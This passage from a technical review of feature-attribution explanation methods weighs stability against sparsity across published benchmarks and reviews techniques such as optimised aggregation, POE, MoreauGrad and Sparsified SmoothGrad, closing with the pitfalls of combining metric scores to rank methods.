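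LIME and Kernel SHAP need separate treatment because LATEC gave them only 10 altered copies of each input. On images, they had to score a 14 × 14 grid of patches from those 10 copies, so almost any fit would be unstable. LIME ranks 16th on max sensitivity and Kernel SHAP 17th. LIME is also the sixth-sparsest method and uses a Lasso as its surrogate model on images, which makes it the closest match in the benchmark to the theorem on sparse learning algorithms. But Kernel SHAP is just as unstable and much less sparse, so a shortage of samples is the simpler explanation for their instability.

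Leaving out both of these and the attention methods strengthens both correlations on images, to +0.70 for max sensitivity and −0.85 for relative input stability. Poorly sampled methods therefore do not explain the disagreement between the metrics.

The results also depend on the type of model. For images, LRP ties for the best rank on robustness and for third on sparsity on the two convolutional networks, so it is both stable and sparse there. On the transformer, it ranks second on sparsity but falls to 14th on robustness. Klein and colleagues had to use a different propagation rule for transformers, and they say that this rule biases LRP's results. LRP's poor overall robustness on images is therefore due more to that version of LRP than to sparsity.

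### Adding noise within one method

In LATEC, Klein and colleagues also applied SmoothGrad, which averages attributions over noisy copies of the input, to five of the best methods on images. They report that it made the explanations from three of them substantially less complex but did not substantially improve robustness or faithfulness.

It's odd that a smoothing technique would improve sparsity but not stability. The test may have been too coarse to detect an improvement in stability, because most of the rescaled max sensitivity scores were between 0.99 and 1.00, with or without smoothing.

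Klein and colleagues got a clearer result from a related test of Expected Gradients, which has a setting that adds noise to its sampled images, much as SmoothGrad does. They tried three combinations of settings on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and found that adding this noise significantly reduced complexity and also improved the robustness scores.

Both results are consistent with random errors of different signs canceling. Expected Gradients was the least sparse method on images, so it may have had an unusual amount of noise to remove. The improvement might be smaller for a method such as LRP that is already sparse.

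### The climate study

Bommer and colleagues included average sensitivity itself among their metrics. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network to recognise which decade a temperature map came from, using maps with 13,680 grid points. They scored up to ten attribution methods on 50 maps, with 10 noisy copies of each map for the stability metrics.

They converted each metric into a skill score, where 0 means no better than a random explanation and 1 means perfect. For a metric with a best value of 0, the skill is

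$$S = 1 - \frac{q_m}{q_r}$$

where $q_m$ is the method's score and $q_r$ is the random explanation's score.

On the fully connected network, every method had a skill between 0.85 and 0.93 on both average sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate. Integrated Gradients, LRP and Input × Gradient were about as stable as the gradient method and its smoothed versions, but they had better Gini sparseness and were more faithful. However, their explanations changed less than they should have in tests that scramble the model's weights.

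This is weaker evidence against a trade-off than it seems. The stability skills are close together partly because the standard is so easy: the random explanation is redrawn for every noisy copy, so it is about as unstable as an explanation can be. A skill of 0.93 means that a method has 7% of the random explanation's instability, and a skill of 0.85 means 15%, so two methods with similar skills could differ in instability by a factor of about two.

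The advantage in sparsity also comes partly from how the attributions are calculated. The researchers standardised the maps so that an average temperature is 0. Input × Gradient therefore gives no attribution to a place with an average temperature, even if the model reacts strongly to it. This makes the explanation sparser by hiding those places. Integrated Gradients does the same when its baseline is all zeros, as it was here.

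The difference in sparsity appears on the Gini index but hardly at all on entropy. All the methods had low skill on complexity, which Bommer and colleagues attribute to noise in the climate data. The skill score also contributes to the low values. Because entropy is a logarithm, even a large cut in the number of effective grid points raises the skill only a little. A random map of this size has a complexity of about 9.3, or 11,300 effective grid points. A method that cut the number of points to 4,400 would get a skill of only 0.10, and one that used 100 would get 0.51. The highest skill on Gini sparseness was 0.47, which corresponds to a Gini index of about 0.65, compared with 0.33 for a random map.

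Smoothing had mixed effects. Averaging over noisy inputs (SmoothGrad), noisy copies of the model (NoiseGrad) or both (FusionGrad) did not make the gradient method significantly more stable on the fully connected network. NoiseGrad and FusionGrad did make its explanations slightly sparser. On the convolutional network, SmoothGrad and FusionGrad improved stability, but NoiseGrad made it worse.

Bommer and colleagues found that the most stable method on the convolutional network was a version of LRP that uses different rules for different layers. Its explanations were also simpler, but less faithful.

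### The 2026 benchmark on tabular data

Pereira and colleagues measured average sensitivity and complexity for LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 tabular datasets. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a boosted-tree model (XGBoost) on each dataset. They then chose up to five samples per class that all three models classified correctly, and up to five that all three misclassified.

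They grouped the results by the models' F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Ten F1 ranges and two kinds of sample give 20 groups. The table gives the simple mean of the published averages for those groups.

| Method | Average sensitivity | Complexity | Effective number of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.22 | 3.29 | 27 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1.16 | 3.49 | 33 |
| Feature ablation | 0.23 | 2.16 | 9 |

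Kernel SHAP was the least stable and least sparse method in all 20 groups. The gap was largest for samples that the most accurate models got wrong. On those samples, feature ablation scored 0.019 on average sensitivity and 2.570 on complexity, while Kernel SHAP scored 1.456 and 5.218. The complexity scores correspond to an effective number of 13 features for feature ablation and 185 for Kernel SHAP.

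That extreme result probably comes from very few datasets. Accurate models make few mistakes, and Kernel SHAP's complexity ranges only from 5.14 to 5.30 for the samples these models got wrong, compared with 3.66 to 5.25 for the samples they got right.

LIME and feature ablation show something like a trade-off. Feature ablation gave sparser explanations in every group, but LIME gave more stable ones in half of the groups. The choice between them therefore depends on the data and on how much the reader values each property.

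### Too few samples hurt both scores

Kernel SHAP probably did poorly because it used only 200 samples per explanation. The datasets have 93 features on average, which leaves about two samples for each attribution. One dataset has 1,776 features, and 200 model outputs can't determine 1,776 attributions without further assumptions.

Random errors in the attributions make explanations less stable and less sparse. A larger budget might therefore improve both scores, so these results don't show that Shapley values are inherently unstable or diffuse.

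Feature ablation has no such sampling error, but it doesn't necessarily need less compute, since replacing one feature at a time takes about 1,777 model runs for the largest dataset.

The models may also have improved feature ablation's results. Random forests and XGBoost have flat regions where small changes to the input don't affect the output. There, a little noise can leave every attribution unchanged, and replacing an unimportant feature can leave the output exactly the same. Feature ablation's lowest average sensitivity was 0.000 in 12 of the 20 groups, which fits this explanation.

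LIME may also have been stable because its attributions were small. Its surrogate model was a ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero, and a narrow kernel gave most of the altered copies little weight. Small attributions would have small distances between them, unless the scores were normalised. LIME was also the least faithful method. For correctly predicted samples, its mean faithfulness correlation over the ten groups was 0.14, compared with 0.42 for Kernel SHAP and 0.88 for feature ablation. Pereira and colleagues warn that this metric favours feature ablation, because both replace features and measure the change in output.

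LIME's results are also inconsistent, because its mean max sensitivity is lower than its mean average sensitivity in 4 of the 20 groups. This is impossible if both metrics use the same noisy copies, since the largest distance can't be below the average. The two metrics probably used different copies or settings.

### Datasets with more features

Pereira and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between complexity and the number of features in a dataset. Some correlation is inevitable because the maximum complexity is the logarithm of the number of features. This maximum is 1.39 for their smallest dataset, which has 4 features, and 7.48 for their largest, which has 1,776. The highest complexity for Kernel SHAP was 7.19, or about 1,300 effective features, which almost certainly comes from the largest dataset.

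Average sensitivity also tended to rise with the number of features, though less strongly. The two metrics can therefore appear to improve together just because some datasets have fewer features.

We can see this in the table, which gives each method's Spearman correlation between average sensitivity and complexity across the ten ranges of F1.

| Method | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
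|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.93 | +0.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | +0.45 | +0.83 |
| Feature ablation | −0.25 | −0.14 |

LIME and Kernel SHAP, which rely on random samples, became less stable and less sparse on the same groups of datasets, but feature ablation did not. A fixed number of samples, 200 here, may become inadequate as features are added, which would explain this pattern, although ten groups are too few to rule out other causes. Pooling all the datasets could make this effect look like evidence that stability and sparsity reinforce each other.

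### Sorting the results by what they compare

These results conflict less if we separate them by what changes and what stays the same.

| What changes | Results |
|---|---|
| Settings of one method | AVA was more stable on three datasets and clearly less sparse on one. Extra noise in Expected Gradients improved both properties. |
| Attribution method | Some methods did better on both properties, such as feature ablation compared with Kernel SHAP. Others did better on only one. |
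| Stability metric | The correlation on LATEC's images went from +0.58 to −0.58. |

The most direct way to test whether making explanations more stable makes them less sparse is to change one method's settings while keeping the model and data the same. The few results from such tests are mixed. Of the eight versions of Shapley values in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study, the sparsest was also the least stable. This fits a trade-off, but one extreme case doesn't establish a trend across all eight.

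Comparing different methods shows whether users have to choose between low sensitivity and low complexity in practice. Often they don't, because one method is noisier than another. But these comparisons can't show why, since methods also differ in units, sampling error and whether they multiply by the input.

Changing only the stability metric does not change the explanations, so when the correlation reverses, the reversal must come from the metric. A trade-off that appears only with relative stability is therefore weak evidence about average sensitivity.

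A more decisive experiment, which none of these studies included, would vary smoothing gradually and measure average sensitivity, complexity and faithfulness on the same inputs at each step.

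## Can an explanation be both stable and sparse?

An explanation can be both stable and sparse. Several methods can lower both average sensitivity and complexity without ignoring the model, but they usually make the explanation less faithful, take more computation or require a different model.

How much an explanation can improve depends on where it starts. One explanation dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of explanations that no other explanation dominates. A noisy Kernel SHAP explanation is probably far from the front, so taking more samples can make it both more stable and sparser. An explanation on the front can improve on one metric only by getting worse on another. Faithfulness is one of these metrics, so a method that lowers both average sensitivity and complexity may do so by making explanations less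 faithful.

### Mixing existing explanations

Bhatt and colleagues describe two procedures for lowering complexity, both of which start with explanations of the same input from several methods. One, region shrinking, is the search over pairwise mixtures described earlier. The other resembles gradient descent. It moves from each explanation towards their average, changing one feature at a time and keeping a change only if complexity falls. It also moves from the average towards each explanation, then returns the least complex result. This can't be more complex than the simplest original explanation, because the procedure includes a walk that starts from that explanation, and complexity never rises during a walk.

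For the handwritten 4, the step-by-step procedure reduced the effective number of pixels from 40 to 36, while region shrinking reduced it to 25. Bhatt and colleagues give results for only this one image, and they don't report how faithful the new explanations are. Both procedures could easily make explanations less stable, because they choose a new mixture for every input, so two similar images could get different mixtures.

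Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, choose the weights to improve stability, faithfulness or both. Suppose $\phi^1, \dots, \phi^k$ are explanations from $k$ methods, with non-negative weights $\omega_i$ that add up to 1. If the weights stay fixed while noise $\varepsilon$ changes the input, the average squared change in the mixture is

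$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\Big\|\sum_i \omega_i\,\Delta^i\Big\|_2^2 = \sum_{i,j}\omega_i\,\omega_j\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\Delta^i\cdot\Delta^j\big], \qquad \Delta^i = \phi^i(x) - \phi^i(x+\varepsilon)$$

This is a convex quadratic function of the weights, so a standard solver can find the best mixture. Infidelity is also quadratic in the weights, which makes it possible to minimise the sum of the two.

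The formula also shows why a mixture can be more stable than any single method in it. If two methods change by equal amounts but in unrelated directions, an equal mixture has half the squared sensitivity of either one. So the least sensitive mixture of two methods doesn't always give all the weight to one of them, contrary to what Bhatt and colleagues had argued.

Decker and colleagues tested this with seven gradient-based methods on 500 ImageNet photographs. They used 50 noisy copies of each photograph to choose the weights and 200 new ones to measure average sensitivity.

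| Model | Most stable single method | Equal weights | Weights chosen for stability | Weights chosen for stability and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.515 | 0.596 | 0.424 | 0.456 |
| AlexNet | 0.430 | 0.480 | 0.349 | 0.364 |
| ResNet18 | 0.483 | 0.529 | 0.410 | 0.427 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.747 | 0.586 | 0.505 | 0.536 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.554 | 0.663 | 0.473 | 0.483 |

Equal weights were worse than the most stable single method on four of the five models, while both kinds of optimised weights were better on all five. In a separate test of faithfulness, which used partly different methods and models, weights chosen for both goals gave an infidelity 2% to 12% lower than the best single method's. Weights chosen for stability alone gave an infidelity 9% to 21% higher than weights chosen for faithfulness alone.

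These mixtures are therefore more stable and faithful than single methods, but probably not sparser. Decker and colleagues rescale attributions to lie between 0 and 1, which prevents positive and negative values from cancelling, so a mixture is at least as complex as the sparsest explanation in it.

In an appendix, they suggest adding complexity as an objective. They measure it by capping each attribution at a small threshold, squaring the results and summing them, which roughly counts the features above the threshold. But their guarantee that a mixture scores no worse than the weighted average of its parts fails for this measure. With a threshold of 0.1, the explanations (1, 0) and (0, 1) each score 0.01, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), scores 0.02.

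Sparser explanations are sometimes also more stable and faithful. Decker and colleagues combined six versions of LIME, with no, low or high sparsity, and chose the weights for stability and faithfulness. The sparser versions got significantly more weight when the object in the photograph was small than when it was large. Forcing the same sparsity on every explanation would lose the benefit of matching sparsity to the size of the object.

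The method requires 350 extra explanations per photograph, because it measures the stability of seven explanation methods on 50 noisy copies. The best weights also vary between photographs, often across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. If similar inputs each get their own weights, their explanations can differ because the weights do. The formula above leaves out this effect.

### Searching for a set of explanations

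In *Multi-objective Feature Attribution Explanation For Explainable Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) treat faithfulness, sensitivity and complexity as separate objectives from the start. Their framework, MOFAE, returns a set of explanations with different trade-offs, so nobody has to decide in advance how much each objective matters.

MOFAE searches with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, makes new ones by combining and randomly altering existing ones, and favours those that score well. With several objectives, it favours candidates that few or no others dominate. It usually also favours candidates that differ from the rest, so that the population spreads along the Pareto front.

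Wang and colleagues first found that metrics for faithfulness, sensitivity and complexity conflict, then compared MOFAE with six other methods on eight datasets. They report that MOFAE can provide explanations that are more faithful, less sensitive and less complex than those of the other methods. This is the most direct evidence that common methods fall short of the Pareto front, since MOFAE improved all three properties at once. However, MOFAE had an advantage because it optimises these properties directly, while existing methods consider only faithfulness or no metric at all.

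A competing paper, *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024), tested MOFAE on simple mathematical functions whose best trade-offs could be computed. MOFAE missed large parts of the front for some functions and returned dominated explanations for another. It took about 41 seconds per run, compared with 0.39 seconds for SmoothGrad and 0.13 for LIME. Its search is random, so users can't request a particular balance.

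### Choosing the balance in advance

Tadesse and colleagues' own method, Property Optimized Explanations (POE), lets the user set that balance with weights. It treats the attributions themselves as unknowns and solves for the best ones. For inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with explanations $w_1, \dots, w_N$, one version minimises

$$\lambda_F\sum_n\|w_n-\nabla f(x_n)\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda_R\sum_{n,n'}S_{nn'}\|w_n-w_{n'}\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda_C\sum_n\|w_n\|_1$$

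The first term penalises differences from the model's gradient, the second penalises differences between the explanations of similar inputs, and the third penalises the total size of the attributions. $S_{nn'}$ is the similarity of two inputs, and the user chooses the three weights, $\lambda_F$, $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_C$.

The problem is quadratic and has an exact solution without the third term. Adding that term keeps the problem convex, and the optimum can be found by solving a sequence of quadratic problems. Tadesse and colleagues can penalise the largest difference between explanations instead of the average difference.

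But POE can control complexity only if all the inputs are known in advance. A lender could use it to explain last month's decisions together, for example. When inputs arrive one at a time, as new loan applications do, Tadesse and colleagues use Gaussian process regression, a statistical method for estimating functions. That version handles faithfulness, average stability and smoothness (giving similar features similar attributions), but not complexity.

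To see what the penalties do, we can apply them to the loan applicant and her third neighbour. Suppose the model's gradients are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the applicant and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) for the neighbour. The table uses weights of 1 for faithfulness, 0.5 for stability (counting the pair once) and 0.2 for complexity.

| | Gradient | Stability penalty only | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's explanation | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.525, 0.375, 0.1) | (0.425, 0.275, 0) |
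| Complexity | 0.898 | 0.936 | 0.670 |
| Distance to neighbour's explanation | 0.424 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| Same distance, each total scaled to 1 | 0.424 | 0.212 | 0.303 |
| Distance from the gradient | 0 | 0.106 | 0.203 |

The stability penalty halves the distance between the two explanations but slightly raises complexity. Adding the complexity penalty removes credit history and subtracts 0.1 from each of the other attributions. The final explanation is more stable and sparser than the gradient, but less faithful to it.

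The complexity penalty doesn't change the distance between the explanations, but it makes their totals smaller. Normalising the explanations then raises the distance from 0.212 to 0.303, so part of the trade-off between stability and sparsity reappears.

The penalty also differs from entropy, because halving every attribution would halve the penalty but leave the complexity score unchanged. The faithfulness term keeps the method from shrinking every attribution to zero, but it measures faithfulness as closeness to the gradient. The gradient can badly misrepresent how much a feature contributed, as the curve $1 - e^{-5x}$ showed.

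Tadesse and colleagues found that, for most of their test functions, POE was the only method that covered the whole trade-off front between faithfulness and stability. Increasing the noise in SmoothGrad sometimes made its explanations both less faithful and less stable.

For $f(x) = \sum_d x_d^3$, the gradient for each feature is $3x_d^2$. Averaging it over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\delta$ gives $3x_d^2 + 3\delta^2$. Every attribution increases by the same amount at every input, so the distances between explanations don't change, but faithfulness falls. Smoothing can also make explanations less sparse. At the input (2, 0, 0), smoothing with $\delta = 1$ changes the explanation from (12, 0, 0) to (15, 3, 3) and raises complexity from 0 to 0.80. For $f(x) = \sum_d e^{x_d}$, smoothing multiplies every attribution by $e^{\delta^2/2}$, which makes explanations less faithful and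 moves them further apart.

POE is best understood as a way to move along the front deliberately. It took less than 0.01 seconds per setting on small problems, but Tadesse and colleagues say it is slower when it has to solve a quadratic program and difficult to scale to larger problems. Their main stability tests weighted all pairs of inputs equally, regardless of distance. Average sensitivity compares only nearby inputs, so an explanation could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

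### Soft thresholds

Setting small attributions to zero makes an explanation sparser, but a hard cutoff can make it unstable. With a cutoff of 0.1, attributions of 0.101 and 0.099 become 0.101 and 0, so the gap between them grows about 50-fold. A soft threshold also subtracts 0.1 from every attribution above the cutoff, so the same two values become 0.001 and 0. Soft thresholding never moves two attributions further apart.

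MoreauGrad, which Zhang and Farnia (2023), in *MoreauGrad*, introduced, combines a soft threshold with smoothing. The sparse version searches for a nearby input that lowers the model's score for the predicted class, with a penalty for moving away from the original:

$$\tilde{x}^* = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}}\; f(\tilde{x}) + \frac{1}{2\rho}\|\tilde{x}-x\|_2^2 + \eta\|\tilde{x}-x\|_1$$

The explanation is how far each feature moved, divided by $\rho$. (Its signs are the reverse of the gradient's, which doesn't affect complexity.) The squared penalty makes the explanation change gradually as the input changes. The absolute penalty creates the soft threshold, so a feature moves only if the slope of the score is steeper than $\eta$, and the others get an attribution of exactly zero.

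If the input changes by at most $\epsilon$ in $L_2$ distance, the explanation changes by at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\min\{\rho,\; 1/\lambda-\rho\}}, \qquad 0<\rho<\frac{1}{\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ limits how sharply the model's score can curve downwards. The bound is lowest at $\rho = 1/(2\lambda)$, where it equals $2\lambda\epsilon$. It doesn't depend on $\eta$, so making the explanation sparser doesn't weaken the guarantee.

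This comes about as close as any of these methods to separating the two properties, but a ReLU network can have sharp downward bends, for which no value of $\lambda$ is large enough. Zhang and Farnia solve this by first averaging the model over Gaussian noise. This makes $\lambda$ equal to $L/\sigma$, where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the output can change and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The explanation then describes the smoothed model instead of the original, and every step of the search must average gradients over several noisy copies.

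The guarantee also applies only before normalisation. The explanations (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52) are 0.057 apart. A soft threshold of 0.45 turns them into (0.07, 0.03) and (0.03, 0.07), which are still 0.057 apart. But rescaling each to sum to 1 gives (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), which are 0.57 apart, so a reader who looks at proportions would see ten times as much change.

Zhang and Farnia report that MoreauGrad can outperform standard gradient methods in sparsity and robustness on image datasets. For two of the three datasets, they trained networks with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that fits the guarantee's assumptions better than ReLU does.

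They also propose a version that sets whole groups of features to zero together. For images, this could produce a few connected regions instead of scattered pixels. The regions may be easier to read, although pixel-level entropy wouldn't reflect whether the pixels are connected.

### Thresholding before averaging

Sparsified SmoothGrad, from Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, also combines a threshold with smoothing:

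1. Make many noisy copies of the image.
2. Compute the absolute gradient for each copy.
3. In each copy, set the largest 10% of the values, say, to 1 and the rest to 0.
4. Average the results.

A pixel's final score is the share of copies in which it was among the most important. Strictly, each of a pixel's three colour values gets its own score, but "pixel" is simpler here.

Levine and colleagues guarantee that a minimum number of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels will stay in the top $K$ after a small change to the image. Suppose $K$ is 10, and the 8th-highest score is far enough above the 12th-highest that no allowed change can reverse their order. Then at least 8 of the 10 pixels must stay. If three dropped out, at least one would come from the top 8, and at least one of their replacements would come from 12th place or lower. That replacement would then outrank a pixel from the original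 top 8, which the gap rules out.

With $a_{[i]}$ for the $i$-th highest score and $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the gap is large enough to keep at least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels if

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(a_{[i]})-\frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right)\ge a_{[2K-i]}$$

where $\rho$ is now the largest allowed $L_2$ change to the image and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. For example, if $\rho$ is 0.03 and $\sigma$ is 0.1, a pixel with a score of 0.90 will stay ahead of any pixel with a score of 0.75 or less.

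This guarantee covers very small changes. Levine and colleagues show results for an $L_2$ change of 0.03 across the whole image, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Quantus's default noise would move a 224 × 224 colour image about 1,500 times as far. The guarantee also takes a lot of computation. With the usual 50 noisy copies, the sampling error is too large for the guarantee to be useful, so Levine and colleagues used 8,192.

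Sparsified SmoothGrad can't produce a very sparse explanation by the entropy metric. No score can exceed 1, and if each copy marks 10% of 150,528 values, the scores add up to about 15,053. The effective number of features is therefore at least 15,053, and the complexity is at least 9.62 out of a maximum of 11.92. The gradient of a single copy has no such minimum.

Sparsified SmoothGrad's strong guarantee comes largely from ignoring differences among the most important pixels, not from removing small values. A variant of the method keeps intermediate values and sets only a chosen share of the largest ones to 1. The guarantee is almost as strong as the original method's when that share is 1%, but nearly useless when it is zero, even though the variant still removes the smallest 90% of values. Ignoring differences among the top pixels also discards information that a sparse explanation would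 need, so the method gains certified stability but doesn't escape the trade-off.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, also threshold and smooth explanations, but they certify each pixel separately, so a reader can see which parts of an explanation are reliable. A guarantee about overlap gives only the number of top pixels that will remain. Their approach works with any attribution method because it needs only the method's output.

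### Changing the model

The methods so far take the model as given. Training a different one can improve both properties.

Adversarial training makes gradients sparser because it penalises the sum of their absolute values. For a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, this sum also limits how much the explanation can change. Integrated Gradients gives feature $i$ an attribution of $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, so if each feature changes by up to $\varepsilon$, the total absolute change in the explanation is at most $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$.

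Chalasani and colleagues proved that, for single-layer networks, normal training with a penalty for unstable explanations is equivalent to adversarial training. They also found that adversarial training made explanations sparser in deeper image networks, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary test images.

*Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) adapts model training to produce gradient explanations with a chosen structure, such as sparse or connected regions, so the explanations don't have to be altered afterwards.

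The evidence on stability is less consistent. Yeh and colleagues found that adversarial training lowers sensitivity, but Levine and colleagues observed that the standard version did not make gradient explanations robust to deliberate attacks. Mehrpanah and colleagues compared adversarial training with other ways of training a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on ten classes of photographs. They rescaled explanations to an $L_2$ length of 1 and measured sensitivity as the largest change in them that an attack could find.

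| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT accuracy | ViT sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Smoother activation function after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

A high learning rate gave nearly the best accuracy and stability with no extra computation per training step. The penalty on input gradients did about as well but made training roughly four times slower. For ResNet-50, a sensitivity of 0.61 means that an explanation turns by about 36 degrees under attack, and 0.10 means that it turns by about 6 degrees.

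With a high learning rate, training steps overshoot where the training loss curves sharply, so training can settle only in flatter regions. Mehrpanah and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, this flatness also limits how sharply the loss curves as the input changes. The gradient then changes more slowly from one input to the next.

The last row of the table shows why explanations alone are not enough to judge a model. Replacing ReLU with a smoother function after training made ResNet-50's explanations almost perfectly stable but reduced its accuracy to 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

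These results don't show that a high learning rate makes gradient explanations sparser, because the comparison covers accuracy, stability and compute but not complexity. The gain in accuracy may also be smaller against a better-tuned baseline, since Mehrpanah and colleagues deliberately set the ordinary learning rate low enough for all the alternatives to train successfully. They also trained every model from scratch on a small dataset, so it is uncertain whether the benefit extends to large pretrained models.

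## Should the two scores be combined to rank attribution methods?

Average sensitivity and complexity are both worth measuring, but adding them together is a poor way to rank attribution methods. An explanation that ignores the model can get a good total, and which method ranks first can depend on which others are in the comparison. It is safer to discard unfaithful methods, list the ones that no other method dominates, and choose among them based on the task.

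### Why measure both

Each score detects a failure that the other misses. An explanation that always gives every feature an equal share has an average sensitivity of 0 but the highest possible complexity. An explanation that gives all the weight to one feature, but switches to a different feature when the input changes slightly, has a complexity of 0 but a high average sensitivity.

Reporting only one score also makes it easy to improve the score without improving the explanation. Suppose the lender averages every applicant's explanation with equal attributions, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The added part is the same for everyone, so it cancels when we compare two explanations, and the average sensitivity falls by half, from 0.236 to 0.118. Faithfulness correlation stays at 0.98 because adding the same amount to every attribution doesn't affect it. But the complexity of the applicant's explanation rises from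 0.898 to 1.051, close to the maximum of 1.099.

The lender could also do the reverse and keep only the largest attribution in each explanation. Complexity would drop to 0, but average sensitivity would double to 0.471, because the third neighbour's explanation would contain debt instead of income.

Neither metric needs the true explanation, so a lender can compute both for a model already in use.

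### A useless explanation can win

The main objection to ranking methods on these two scores is that neither depends on whether the explanation is correct. The constant explanation (1, 0, 0) gets 0, the best possible value, on both, so it ranks first under any sensible way of combining them. A Pareto front doesn't help, because the constant explanation dominates every method that scores above 0 on either metric.

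The best reply is to require a minimum level of faithfulness before comparing anything else. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) take a similar precaution in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*. They note that an explanation made entirely of zeros is perfectly sparse but useless, so they look for the most faithful explanation that meets each requirement, such as sparsity or stability. In one of their examples, the explanation that is both sparse and stable is (−1.00, 0, 0, 0.57) for two different inputs, with values chosen to fit the model as well as those requirements allow.

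One reasonable minimum for faithfulness is the score of a good fixed explanation, such as each feature's average attribution over the whole dataset. A method that can't beat this adds nothing about individual cases. The evaluator has to compare the two on many inputs, since a fixed explanation can do well on a single one.

If faithfulness only has to meet a minimum, a method can still improve its sensitivity and complexity scores by becoming less faithful, down to that minimum. Evaluators should therefore report faithfulness as a third score, not just as pass or fail.

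### Which faithfulness metric should set the minimum?

Faithfulness metrics also disagree with one another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that any two of three common metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One of the three is infidelity. The other two apply to a short list of features:

- **Sufficiency** is how far the model's score falls when only the listed features remain. A small fall is better.
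- **Comprehensiveness** is how far the score falls when the listed features are taken away. A large fall is better.

For example, suppose a model gives an applicant a 0.8 probability of approval. A high income or a low debt is enough to add 0.6, but having both adds nothing more. A long credit history adds the other 0.2. Compare two explanations that each name one feature:

| Feature named | Fall when only it remains | Fall without it |
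|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.2 | 0 |
| Credit history | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Income does better on sufficiency, and credit history does better on comprehensiveness. Both results are accurate, because income alone is enough to produce most of the model's score, but the score doesn't depend on income, since low debt has the same effect.

The paper argues that such conflicts arise mostly because the metrics test different claims, not because of measurement error. A list of features doesn't specify which claim is intended, so the evaluator should choose a metric that fits how people will use the explanation.

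Its main example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to give the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and recent applications. Yet fixing either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than fixing either reason in the notice. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use were wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

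The choice of metric also matters in ordinary benchmarks. Pereira and colleagues used two faithfulness metrics on their 32 tabular datasets. These are the simple means over their ten performance groups, for samples that the models got right:

| Method | Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Feature ablation | 0.88 | 0.50 |

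A minimum of 0.3 on Faithfulness Estimate would exclude LIME. No minimum on Selectivity, which tracks the model's output as features are removed in order of importance, could meaningfully separate the three methods. An evaluator who saw these numbers first could pick the metric that gives the result they want.

### The winner can depend on the losers

Another objection, which applies even when every method is faithful, is that average sensitivity and complexity have different units and must be put on a common scale before they can be added. The usual approach is to apply min-max scaling, which sets the best method on each metric to 0 and the worst to 1, and then average the two results. Another approach is to rank the methods on each metric and add the ranks.

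Suppose method A has an average sensitivity of 0.10 and a complexity of 3.0, while method B has an average sensitivity of 0.50 and a complexity of 1.0. Each is best on one metric and worst on the other, so they tie under both approaches.

Now add method D, with (1.30, 2.0). B dominates D, so nobody should choose D. Or add method E instead, with (0.30, 5.0), which A dominates. Lower totals are better:

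| Methods compared | Min-max average, A | Min-max average, B | Sum of ranks, A | Sum of ranks, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3 | 3 |
| A, B and D | 0.50 | 0.17 | 4 | 3 |
| A, B and E | 0.25 | 0.50 | 3 | 4 |
| A, B, D and E | 0.25 | 0.17 | 4 | 4 |

Adding only D puts B ahead of A, and adding only E puts A ahead of B, although A and B themselves have not changed. With all four methods, B is ahead on the min-max average but tied with A on ranks.

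The min-max result changes because D stretches the sensitivity scale. The gap of 0.40 between A and B used to cover the whole scale and now covers only a third of it. E does the same to the complexity scale. The ranks change because D comes between B and A on complexity, while E comes between A and B on sensitivity. Summing the ranks is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule known to have the same weakness.

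A researcher who prefers B could easily exploit this by adding a very unstable method, perhaps Kernel SHAP with too few samples. Even adding a method that is worse than both A and B on both metrics, such as one scoring (1.30, 3.2), gives B the better min-max average, though the rank totals stay tied.

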